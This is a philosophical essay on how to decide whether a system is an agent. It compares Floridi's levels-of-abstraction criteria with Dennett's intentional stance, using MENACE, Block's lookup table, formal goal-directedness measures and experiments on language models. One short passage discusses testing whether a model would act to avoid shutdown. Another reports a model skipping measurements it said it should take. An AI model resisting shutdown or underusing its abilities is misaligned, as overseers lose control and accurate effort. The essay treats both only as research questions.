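Floridi says that his structuralism rests on particular differences rather than abstract, universal patterns. He takes this contrast from the philosophy of mathematics and does not direct it at Dennett, but it fits Dennett's stockbroker example well. An order for 500 shares is abstract, because indefinitely many movements could count as placing it. On Floridi's view, the movements and their effects would belong to the system, but they would be an agent's act only in a model of it.

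The two accounts disagree about what follows when one description includes an agent and another does not. For Dennett, finding a pattern in one description is enough, even if other descriptions lack it, so a Martian who denies that Jan is an agent has overlooked something. For Floridi, the Martian may be right at its own level of abstraction. That level includes everything that affects what Jan learns, so Jan's transition rules never seem to change. The Martian would be wrong only if it denied Jan's agency without specifying a level.

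Learning how a system works can therefore change Floridi's verdict on whether it is an agent, as it does when someone opens MENACE's boxes and sees how the beads work. Dennett could say that the observer has only found a more exact way to predict the machine, and that any pattern visible in its play is still there. His answer is more plausible when the system is a person. If neuroscientists explained everything that Jan's brain does, people would more naturally say that this explained how Jan manages to be an agent than that it provided a description at which Jan is not one.

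## What counts as evidence of agency

Someone who has watched MENACE play a thousand games has different evidence about the machine from someone who has only counted its beads. Floridi and Sanders would have both observers check whether the machine reacts to its surroundings, changes without a stimulus and revises its own rules through experience. This test requires no predictions, whereas Dennett's requires the observer to make better predictions than could be made with less effort by other means.

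### Changes and predictions

A user could test whether an email filter adapts by sending herself an advertisement, which the filter lets through. She then marks ten similar messages as junk and sends the same advertisement again. If the filter now removes it, the same input has led to a different response because of the messages she marked. As far as she can see, the filter's rule has changed, and she does not need to know whether the filter believes anything to run this test.

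Floridi does not always meet this standard. He compares how various things would look to a video camera over 30 seconds, setting aside what the observer already knows about them. He lists the solar system as autonomous and adaptable, and a thermostat as interactive and adaptable but not autonomous, yet 30 seconds of film would hardly show a change in the rules of either. He also says that the hospital thermostat is not adaptable. Both classifications could be right, since he describes the two thermostats at different levels of abstraction, but he mentions no observation that would justify the difference.

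Dennett's evidence also comes mainly from behaviour. In *Get Real*, a reply to his critics, Dennett (1994) counts explanations after the event as proper uses of the intentional stance. Suppose an observer assumes that a professor has seen her keys, but the professor then says something that would make no sense if she had. The observer should conclude that she did not see them. This is weak evidence by itself, because the observer chose the belief to fit what the professor said. The new ascription becomes more credible if it leads to a successful prediction, such as that she will keep looking for her keys.

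A small change to MENACE would remove one kind of evidence and leave the other. Suppose the operator stops altering the beads after the thousandth game. An observer who starts recording then will find no change in the machine's rules, so at that level of abstraction MENACE is not adaptable and therefore not an agent. But it plays as well as before, and its moves are just as predictable on the assumption that it wants to avoid losing.

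Now suppose that, from the first game onwards, the operator responds to results only by adding one lilac bead to the opening box after each loss. After 12 losses, the probability of opening in the middle of a side has risen from 4/12 to 16/24, regardless of which openings lost those games. Experience has changed the machine's rule, so at the tournament level it is adaptable and an agent. But its moves after the opening remain random, and no desire we could sensibly ascribe to it would help predict them.

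The two tests also give different results for more familiar systems. In this table, an asterisk marks a verdict that seems to follow from an account but that its authors did not give.

| System | Floridi and Sanders's criteria | Dennett's intentional stance |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | Not an agent | Not an intentional system* |
| Thermostat | Not an agent | Intentional system, of a very modest kind |
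| Fixed chess program | Not an agent* | Intentional system |
| Learning spam filter | Agent, if the user cannot see the code | Borderline* |
| Company | Agent, at a suitable level | Intentional system |

Dennett requires that the intentional stance add predictive power. A seismologist gains none by supposing that an earthquake wants to relieve the pressure in a fault. Dennett's remark that lightning wants to find the best way to ground makes it hard to exclude earthquakes completely, but such cases fail his requirement. A spam filter is a less clear case. Its user can say that it knows what she dislikes, but she could make much the same predictions by assuming that it removes messages similar to those she has removed.

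The fixed chess program responds to its opponent's moves, but its rules stay the same however often it loses. By contrast, Floridi writes that Deep Blue "learnt" from so many games that its programmers could not explain in chess terms how it played, and he uses Deep Blue to illustrate autonomy.

Both accounts count a company as an agent, but on different evidence. Floridi points out that a company interacts with its employees and other organisations, makes changes from within and adapts its strategies. Dennett mentions ascribing culpable motives to IBM, and says one could confirm them by finding a pattern of beliefs and intentions among the people whose joint activity makes up the company's actions. For Floridi, then, a record of the company changing its prices after losing customers would help show that it is an agent. For Dennett, memos about driving a rival out of business would be better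 evidence, even if the company never changed its strategy.

### MENACE with its boxes open

Floridi no longer counts MENACE as adaptable once an observer can see the beads and the operator's instructions. The observer can still predict its play by assuming that it wants not to lose, but can now also use the design stance, so Dennett's test depends on which stance gives better predictions for the effort.

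When the opponent of a well-trained MENACE is about to complete a row, an observer who has never looked inside the machine can predict that it will block by assuming that it wants not to lose. A second observer, who has access to the boxes, finds the one for this position and counts the beads. If nine of the ten beads stand for the blocking move, she predicts a block with a probability of 90% and a blunder with a probability of 10%. She does not need to understand the game, but she has to search about 300 boxes for a prediction only slightly better than the one the first observer made in a moment.

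The design stance gives much better predictions when a position is new to MENACE. Suppose the machine is making its fourth move, three squares are empty, and the box still holds its original three beads, one for each square. A player who wanted not to lose would block, but MENACE blocks only one time in three. An observer could predict this without counting any beads, by knowing that the machine becomes more likely to repeat moves that have worked and otherwise chooses at random. That description takes hardly more effort than ascribing a desire, and it also covers unfamiliar positions.

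MENACE is therefore a weak case for the intentional stance, and an observer could discover this without opening its boxes, by steering it into unfamiliar positions. In its first game, every position is unfamiliar, and assuming that it wants to win gives no useful predictions.

Someone who has read a system's design may still need to talk about beliefs. Dennett holds that no sharp line separates the design stance from the intentional stance. Psychologists studying how a mind works often divide it into parts and describe each part as if it knew or wanted something. Similarly, an engineer might explain a program by saying that one component knows which users are waiting and another decides whose turn is next. The engineer has read the code but still takes the intentional stance toward the components, instead of toward the whole program.

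### The designer's view

Floridi and Sanders allow someone who uses a program and someone who can read its code to reach different conclusions about whether it is an agent. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf argue in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* that the designer's view matters for moral agency even when the user's view is more natural. They ask whether an artificial agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for its behaviour.

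Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf imagine an agent controlled by a table that lists what to do in each situation. The table may be unmodifiable, modifiable or fully modifiable. Because a designer can tell an agent with an unmodifiable table from a human being, they conclude that such an agent is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. They accept that an agent with a fully modifiable table might be capable of a kind of learning and intentionality, and might meet Floridi and Sanders's conditions, but they argue that its designer would still have a strong moral responsibility.

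The distinction between kinds of table could help repair the criterion of adaptability. MENACE's beads form a modifiable table, and anyone who opens the boxes can see the operator modifying it. If adaptability required only that experience change the table, MENACE would still be adaptable with its boxes open. Jan would also remain an agent even if neuroscientists could explain everything that Jan learned. Adaptability would then depend less on what the observer can see. This would make it better evidence about the system, but it would also weaken Floridi and Sanders's claim that whether something counts as an agent varies with the level of abstraction.

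Floridi doubts that tracing an agent's behaviour to its designer would show that it is not a moral agent. By that reasoning, he says, neuroscience might one day force people to conclude that there are no moral agents, not even humans. This is a good reason not to deny moral agency to a system just because someone can explain its behaviour. It is a weaker objection to Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf's conclusion about unmodifiable tables, because learning modifies the human brain.

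### A machine that only looks things up

Users might never discover that they were dealing with an unmodifiable table if it were large enough. The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Its programmers consider every series of sentences that someone could type in an hour and keep those that read as a conversation in which one party always responds sensibly. To give the machine a consistent personality, they might choose the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds all stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the person replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

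Block imagines a machine that could respond sensibly to anything anyone typed for an hour by looking up answers its programmers had stored, but he says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and stored it. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, which is not quite the same as agency, but his argument applies to any test that relies on behaviour alone. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processes that produce it, and that some processes, like looking up stored answers, are not good enough. The processes need not resemble human ones, and he would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours.

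Block compares the machine to Jones, who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. An observer who treated Jones as a brilliant player would predict his moves well, but the brilliance belongs to his opponents. More behaviour would reveal the trick, since Jones would play badly if he had only one opponent, whereas nothing anyone could type within the hour would reveal Block's machine.

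By Floridi and Sanders's criteria, whether the machine is an agent depends on what the observer records. Suppose someone tells it her name and later asks what her name is. It answers correctly, although it could not have done so at the start. If the observer records only the latest question and answer, the machine's rule seems to have changed through experience. The machine is also interactive, and its random choices make it autonomous in the same sense as Floridi's example MENACE, so at this level it is an agent. If the observer can also see the stored conversations, it is clear that the rule never changed. Floridi and Block would therefore both withdraw their first judgement after looking inside. Floridi would do the same for a machine that did learn, like MENACE, but Block might not, because he thinks that people could build an intelligent machine by giving it general ways of learning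 and solving problems.

Dennett regards the machine as a fantasy. In a passage that *GAZP vs. GLUT* quotes, he mocks a later thought experiment for relying on a "'logically possible' but fantastic being" descended from Block's lookup table. Block's own figures show why the table is so fantastic. He cites an estimate that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, the number of possible conversations is:

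(10^15)^100 = 10^1500

A machine that answered by looking up stored conversations would need far more of them than there are particles in the universe. Block points out that storing the conversations as a branching tree would avoid a lot of repetition, and that a vocabulary of 850 words might be enough for ordinary conversation, but he admits that these reductions only postpone the problem. *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015) argues that no machine that merely memorises its answers could pass Turing's test.

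Block replies that his machine need only be logically possible. If intelligence is defined as the capacity to respond sensibly, even an imaginary machine that has this capacity but no intelligence refutes the definition. The objection is strong against a definition but weak against using behaviour as evidence. A doctor can rely on a symptom that only one disease actually causes, even if one can imagine other causes. Similarly, if no table of the required size can exist, a long and sensible conversation is good evidence that something more than a table is producing it.

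Block's machine is a bigger problem for Dennett's definition of an intentional system. In a passage that *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* quotes, Dennett says that Martians clever enough to reach the earth would have beliefs, at least in his technical sense, "no matter what their internal structure". Block's machine would then have beliefs too, because treating it as Aunt Bertha would predict its answers with far less work than searching the table. Dennett could accept this as a harmless result of a technical definition, but then he could not also say that the definition captures everything people mean by a believer.

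An objection based on the table's size does not apply to another of Block's examples, a computer that calculates the movements of every particle in a person's body and uses the results to control a robot. The computer stores no answers, and if it could do the calculations at all, it could run for a decade as easily as for an hour. Block thinks that when this robot seems to do philosophy, it is only calculating trajectories. Dennett would probably disagree, because the chess player in the Game of Life also consists only of a simple rule applied to cells. The calculation would preserve whatever organisation makes the person a thinker, whereas the table replaces that organisation with its results. It seems reasonable to reject the table and accept the simulation, but doing so means that what happens inside a machine matters.

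### Networks that are hard to read

A language model is a neural network that engineers train to continue text. Its weights are the numbers, usually many billions of them, that determine what it writes. Someone who has the weights can inspect every one without learning why the model gives a particular answer. Unlike with MENACE, then, someone can have the designer's view of a language model without understanding its design.

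A language model's weights usually stay fixed in ordinary use, but the model can answer the same question differently after someone gives it new information in a conversation. A user who records only the latest question and answer may therefore see its rule change, as with Block's machine. An engineer who records the weights and the whole conversation sees a fixed calculation. By Floridi's stricter principle, the model is then not adaptable and not an agent, even if the engineer does not understand what the calculation is doing. Floridi's remark about Deep Blue's programmers shows that this problem is not new, but his criteria do not distinguish seeing a rule from understanding it.

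An engineer could find out what a model will write by carrying out the model's calculation, but this would take no less computation than the model itself uses. On Dennett's view, access to the weights is therefore an alternative to the intentional stance only if it provides a description of the model that is simple enough to use.

*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, an online essay from when GPT-4 was the most capable model available, argues that people need the stance to study language models, partly because the models' writing is practically indistinguishable from human writing. But a model that has learned from human writing will tend to produce sentences about wanting things, because people write such sentences. If a model writes that it does not want to be shut down, this is good evidence about the kind of text it produces, and much weaker evidence that it would act to avoid a shutdown.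 A better test would give it a task in which avoiding shutdown required several different actions, none of them mentioned in its instructions. A commenter on the essay adds that people use different versions of the stance for thermostats and human beings, each with its own assumptions, and would have to learn which assumptions suit language models.

Interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a network do, can provide further evidence. Dennett would accept this evidence, since he does not think the skin is an important boundary. A shopping list that mentions cigarettes is evidence of what someone wants, and he thinks a similar list in the brain would have the same status if scientists could read it. He imagines a woman who says she suddenly became aware that she was not alone in the house. If a record of her brain activity contains an event that means roughly "Who's there?",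 it supports her report. If a hidden camera shows her humming contentedly at the time, with no change in her heart rate, she may have made up the story afterwards without realising it. Researchers could similarly check a model's explanation of its own answer. If the explanation for rejecting a document is that its date was wrong, they could look for internal activity that distinguished the wrong date from the right one before the model responded.

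Evidence of beliefs in a model's internal activity is not independent of the intentional stance, because Dennett uses the same principles to interpret parts of a brain as to interpret a whole person. Researchers who expect to find a belief may be too quick to label a pattern of activity as one. They can test the label by changing the activity. Suppose a pattern seems to represent the belief that the user is a child. Strengthening it should make the model choose simpler words, leave out unsuitable jokes and perhaps suggest asking a parent. If only the vocabulary changes, the pattern probably controls vocabulary rather than representing a belief about the user.

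This fits Dennett's view that states range from those locked into a single process to those that can combine with many others, and that the second kind are more like beliefs. He also warns that ordinary talk of beliefs is a great simplification. His example is the philosopher Saul Kripke's character Pierre, who holds conflicting opinions about London because he does not realise that two names refer to the same city. Dennett thinks we can know exactly what state Pierre is in and still be unable to list what he believes. If a model gave one answer in English and another in French, researchers might likewise explain both completely without finding out which it "really" believed.

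Interpretability could eventually weaken the case for treating language models as intentional systems, if researchers found a few internal variables that let them predict a model's actions more simply than they could by attributing beliefs and desires to it. It would strengthen that case if the simplest accurate way to describe those variables was as representations of the model's beliefs and desires.

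## Calculating whether a system is better predicted as an agent

Dennett does not specify how to score predictions made from the intentional stance, or what to compare them with. AI researchers have since proposed formulas that specify both. These formulas make Dennett's test more exact, and they also show how many choices an observer has to make to apply it.

### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) proposed an early version of this calculation. They describe a system either as a device, which maps inputs to outputs by a rule, or as an agent, which does whatever best serves a goal. They present the device description as a counterpart of Dennett's physical stance and leave out the design stance, although a rule such as "turn when there is a wall ahead" is arguably closer to the design stance.

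The better description explains the behaviour more simply. Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a neural network that plays well even without searching ahead. Describing this network as a device takes a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while its goal can be stated in one sentence.

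Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The device description predicts each move from the kind of square ahead and the triangle's previous move. There are six kinds of square and four moves, so there are 24 situations and 4^24 (about 280 trillion) possible rules. The calculation averages over these rules and less reliable versions of them, a combination called a mixture. In a new situation, it gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4. If the triangle then moves left, the probability of left rises to 2/5 the next time the situation occurs, and to 3/6 after another move to the left.

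The agent description assumes that the triangle wants to reach one of the balloons. For each balloon, the calculation finds the best moves from every square and supposes that the triangle usually makes one of them but sometimes errs. It then averages over the possible error rates and the four goals. If agents and devices are equally probable at the outset, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) ÷ [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

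The table gives each description's score as a negative log likelihood. To calculate it, one multiplies the probabilities that the description gave to the actual moves, takes the natural logarithm and reverses the sign. Lower scores are better, and a description that scores 1 lower than another made the path about 2.7 times as probable.

| Path | Device | Agent | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
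| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | under 0.001% |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 99.9% |
| Indirect route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | over 99.99% |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | under 0.001% |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 8% |

For the straight path, the agent description gives a probability of e^−11.31, or about 0.00001225, and the device description gives e^−18.16, or about 0.00000001. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore 0.00001225 ÷ 0.00001226, or about 99.9%. The indirect route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the triangle still counts as an agent because the balloon was hard to reach and few other paths would have reached it.

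When the triangle moves at random, giving each of its 100 moves a probability of 1/4 would score 138.6, which is better than either description. The method still gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, because it compares only the two descriptions and the device description is slightly less bad. A high probability is therefore not enough to show that a description predicts well.

### What the observer fixes in advance

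To use this method, an observer has to specify the inputs, the outputs, the candidate goals and the prior probabilities. The inputs and outputs are observables in Floridi's sense, but the method also assigns probabilities to the outputs, which Floridi's true-or-false predicates cannot express.

The two descriptions of the triangle use different observables. The device's rule depends on the square ahead and the previous move, while the agent's choice depends on its position on a map of the whole grid. In Floridi's terms, the calculation compares descriptions at two levels of abstraction.

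Whether a system counts as an agent can also depend on which goals the observer considers. Orseau and colleagues think the wall-following triangle stops looking like an agent once someone states the simple rule it follows, even though one might be tempted to say it wants to avoid walls. They may be right, but their calculation does not test this, because the only goals it includes are the four balloons. On another path, the triangle heads towards one balloon and then turns towards a different one. The device description scores 64.49 (lower is better), and an agent that can never change its goal scores 92.14, so the triangle looks like a device. If the observer allows the agent to switch goals, its score falls to 30.30 and the triangle is almost certainly an agent.

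Prior probabilities matter most when the evidence is modest. The straight path is about 940 times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. An observer who expected only one system in a thousand to be an agent would therefore now put the probability that this system is an agent at about 49%.

Orseau and colleagues also consider a version that includes every rule a computer could follow. Each extra bit in a rule's description halves its prior probability. But a device's rule can then contain a complete planning program, so describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, however long the observer watches. An observer who can calculate without limit has much less need to mention goals, which is also the problem raised by Dennett's Martian.

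If devices are penalised for computing time, a device whose rule includes a planner receives a large penalty. The agent description is not penalised for its planning, so almost everything may now look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for the length of a goal. This seems reasonable, but nothing in the system's behaviour determines how large the adjustment should be. They call their definition of agency "relative" in the paper's subtitle and describe the resulting probability as subjective.

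### Many interpretations of one system

McGregor and colleagues put no such limits on the goals and beliefs an observer may ascribe, which is why they found at least one permissible ascription for every system. They also assume that the observer knows how the system would respond to any series of inputs, whereas Orseau and colleagues use a single path. Even with this knowledge, the observer cannot determine what the system wants. For example, the observer could ascribe to the circling triangle the belief that leaving its circle would ruin its only chance of success.

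Keeping an interpretation of a system consistent over time can also require ascribing surprising beliefs to it. Suppose that a system's first move either succeeds and leads to room X, or fails and leads to room Y, and that it cannot tell the rooms apart. In each room, a different action brings success. The system is in X 90% of the time, but if its only goal is to succeed at least once, it should always choose the action that works in Y, because in X it has already succeeded. An observer can therefore describe it as certain that it is in Y. McGregor and colleagues prove that, if a system's abilities are unlimited, an observer can always update the beliefs ascribed to it as if it had not yet succeeded. Beliefs are therefore hard to infer from behaviour separately from goals.

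*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) contains the proofs. It also shows that only deterministic behaviour can be uniquely optimal, meaning better than every alternative. A system that chooses randomly between two behaviours can do no better than the more successful of them, so random behaviour is at best one of several optimal behaviours.

This changes if the system's abilities are limited. Suppose a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but cannot remember whether he has already passed one. He will take the first exit if he always turns off and miss both if he never does. Turning off with probability 1/2 at each exit gives him a 1/4 chance of success, the best he can do. McGregor and colleagues use a problem of this kind, known in decision theory as the absent-minded driver, to show that random behaviour can be uniquely optimal for a system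 without memory. They suspect that taking such limits into account might help distinguish good ascriptions from contrived ones.

Their second paper questions whether the approach of Orseau and colleagues can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle, because it assumes that the observer already has a well-defined class of each. The objection is sound against anyone who hopes that agents behave in ways no other system could. It is weaker against the 2018 results, which compare particular devices with agents that want particular balloons. An ascription of agency contrived to reproduce one path must include a description of that path, so an observer who penalises long descriptions will normally give it little weight. Still, the 99.9% for the straight path holds only for an observer who accepts the chosen goals, rules and priors.

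### Systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. A company that sets a price to maximise its profit fits this definition, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become less willing to pay. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would not change if the pipe became wider. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does, and so might mistake the rock for an agent. They add that a system with very few possible behaviours, such as a single choice between two options, has a description too short to compress.

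In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. Ice makes it slip in the wrong direction 25% of the time, and there is cheese on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are:

going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

Experimenters then put the cheese on the left 90% of the time and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. If it starts going left, its behaviour depends on what its moves achieve. Making the mouse slip 75% of the time instead of 25% should also reverse its choice. To find out what it wants, they can make its chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

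This test classifies thermostats differently from Dennett's. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat will not adapt, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues consider the thermostat and the process that created it together to be an agent. Similarly, they count a learning program together with its training as an agent, but generally not the program by itself once its rules stop changing.

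MENACE would probably pass the test while its operator is still adjusting the beads. If the rules changed so that completing a row lost the game, the machine would gradually learn to avoid completing rows. An observer could see this change whether the boxes were open or closed, which is an advantage over Floridi's criterion of adaptability. A language model with fixed weights is harder to classify. Kenton and colleagues point out that one can tell a person in words that the consequences of an action have changed. One can also tell a language model, and if it then acts differently, it seems to adapt without retraining.

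Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies the right agents under several assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally to changes they know about. The result also depends on which variables the model includes. If the observer leaves out the cheese, the procedure identifies the mouse's goal as being in a particular square. Another example is a learning program with an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward they will bring. A detailed model of the program contains two agents with different aims, while a coarser model contains only one agent. Kenton and colleagues call a choice of variables a frame, a term that Abel and colleagues later used in their more general argument about agency.

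### Measuring goal-directedness

Researchers in this field often draw a diagram of the causes at work in a system and mark some of its variables as decisions or utilities (how much the system values an outcome). According to *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), a plain causal diagram can represent Dennett's physical stance, and a diagram with these marks can represent the intentional stance. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much the marks improve prediction. Their measure is:

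goal-directedness = average log probability of the actual choices under the best goal-seeking model − average log probability under random guessing

The goal-seeking models cover every level of success a system could achieve, from the worst possible result for the goal, through the result of random behaviour, to the best possible. Each model is as random as it can be while achieving its level of success, so it adds no other assumptions about the system. This is why the measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness.

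Suppose a mouse can see whether some cheese is on its left or its right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model gives this move a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69, and one that always moved away from it would score the same, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. A system that cannot influence an outcome scores zero for that outcome.

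MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure on simulated programs that cross a windy grid beside a cliff. When the target was a single square, the best possible behaviour scored 37.8 for the goal of reaching it. When the target was three squares long, the score fell to 16.8, because more kinds of behaviour would succeed, which made success weaker evidence of a goal. A search over many possible goals still gave 33.6, because the program always headed for the nearest part of the target, and a narrower goal predicted this better.

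The program had only the broader goal, so the goal that best predicts a system may not be the one it was built to pursue. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) treats this as a general problem, because a system with one goal is hard to distinguish from a system with a more specific version of that goal, whether researchers study behaviour or internal states.

The score also depends on which variables are measured. Any deterministic system is as goal-directed as possible towards its own actions, since one can always suppose that it wants to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would not be very informative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. A system may also score low only because the chosen variables leave out what it was trying to affect. They recommend treating a high score as evidence of a goal,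 but not a low score as evidence that there is none.

Their measure has two advantages over *Discovering Agents*, which MacDermott also worked on. It gives a degree instead of a yes or no, which suits Dennett's view that there is no sharp line between thermostats and people. It also does not require the observer to label some variables, such as how slippery the ice is, as mechanisms. The earlier procedure finds an agent in the mouse example with these labels and none without them, though the causes are the same. But the new measure covers only the conditions in which the system was observed, so a goal that fits well there may fail elsewhere, which the experiments with the ice are better at revealing.

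### Unused abilities

A system can also fail at a task because it lacks the ability, even if it pursues the goal as well as it can. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

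In one task, a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement has a random error of about 10%, but the model can measure as often as it likes. A separate test assesses how accurately it can measure a block when that is its only task. Two blocks chosen at random have an average total height of 15 centimetres. If a model measures accurately enough that it should build towers of 16.8 centimetres, but its towers are 16.2, it has gained 1.2 centimetres over random choice out of an expected 1.8, so it scores 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.67.

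Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. Long conversations did not fully explain the decline, since the Gemini models they checked generally did better when led through the same steps one at a time.

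The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed below the level its abilities allowed. All eight models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

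A low score may also reflect a different goal. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times. A model that stops early might then be sensibly pursuing two goals, building a good tower and finishing quickly. The score measures commitment to the goal in the instructions, so it cannot by itself show how much of an agent the model is.

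### Beliefs inside a language model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined tests of behaviour with a search for beliefs inside the model. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, a text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The model made more mistakes in larger mazes and mazes with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference.

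Objects that merely looked useful did affect the model. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, it collected the key 67% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who assumed that it wanted only to reach the goal would miss this pattern.

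They looked for beliefs by training a second, much smaller network to reconstruct the maze from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity. This network identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually located the model and the goal to within two squares. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were good moves on the reconstructed map, so the model may often have been pursuing the goal with false beliefs about where things were.

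Dennett's observer needs this kind of evidence to blame a mistake on a false belief without inventing the belief afterwards. But some mistakes would fit an inaccurate map by chance. Across the five maze sizes, the real maze accounted for more of the model's moves than the reconstructed map did, about 87% against 82.5%, so Dennett's rule of starting with true beliefs gave better predictions overall. When Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, the fit was better than with the real maze. They interpret this as a sign that the model was uncertain, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to count as sensible.

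The accuracy of the reconstructed map also fell from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned about its move. The accuracy of predicting its next move from its internal activity rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Arghal and colleagues think reasoning may shift the model's activity from representing the maze to choosing an action.

They also tried to change the model's moves by replacing its activity with activity from a maze in which the model or the goal was in a different place. This worked only when they changed every layer at once, and only at the text of the maze or just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the points where they had read the map had no effect. The map is good evidence that the model's activity contains information about the maze, but weaker evidence that the model uses the information in that form to choose its moves.

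## What each account says about artificial moral agents

Floridi defines a moral agent as an agent capable of morally qualifiable action, which is action that can cause moral good or evil. A language model that gets lost in a maze harms nobody, but if it controlled a hospital patient's medication, its mistakes could kill the patient. Floridi and Sanders think that an agent with this capacity is a moral agent. The definition leaves open whether to judge the action by its outcome, by the agent's principles or by the agent's intentions, if it has any.

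### The hospital case

In Floridi's main thought experiment, an observer watches two carers, H and W, through a security camera. Both record data about a patient's health, adjust the room temperature by weighing old information against new, and revise their procedures when a treatment succeeds or fails. At this level of abstraction they meet the three criteria, so both are agents. Floridi then supposes that H kills the patient and W cures her. One is human and the other is a machine, but the observer cannot tell which from the observables. Floridi concludes that anyone who cannot tell them apart should accept that some machines are moral agents.

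An observer who records only weight cannot distinguish a nurse from a sack of cement of the same weight, but this does not show that the sack can do a nurse's job. Similarly, the hospital case supports Floridi's conclusion only if the level of abstraction includes everything that matters to being a moral agent. Floridi accepts this condition and considers whether the level omits goals, intentional states, freedom or responsibility. The case is therefore best understood as challenging anyone who disagrees to name the missing observable.

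Floridi thinks freedom does not distinguish H from W. Both could have acted differently if they had chosen differently, and he says they could have chosen differently because they are informed, interactive, autonomous and adaptable. He avoids the debate about determinism and treats it as enough that artificial agents are non-deterministic. But a radioactive atom is also non-deterministic, and nobody thinks it chooses when to decay. A critic could reasonably say that Floridi assumes the machine chooses without showing that it does.

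His definition also makes moral agency depend on the level of abstraction, so a machine in the hospital may be a moral agent for a nurse but not an agent of any kind for an engineer who has read its code. A coroner investigating the patient's death would want the engineer's evidence, but it would be strange if reading the code could relieve the machine of accountability.

### A threshold for good and evil

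Floridi and Sanders propose to judge a moral agent by a threshold function, which takes the values of all the observables at a level of abstraction and returns another value. People agree in advance on the highest acceptable value, called the tolerance. According to *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, an agent is morally good if all its actions keep the function's value within the tolerance, and morally evil if any action makes the value exceed it.

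For a spam filter, the function could be:

error rate = wrongly filtered messages ÷ all incoming messages

Suppose the tolerance is 2%. Out of 1,000 messages, the filter wrongly removes eight and wrongly delivers four. Its error rate is 12 ÷ 1,000, or 1.2%, so it is morally good. With 30 errors, the filter would have a 3% error rate and be evil. In 2001, Floridi and Sanders counted even a single error as evil, but Floridi later thought a percentage was more realistic for a filter that keeps learning.

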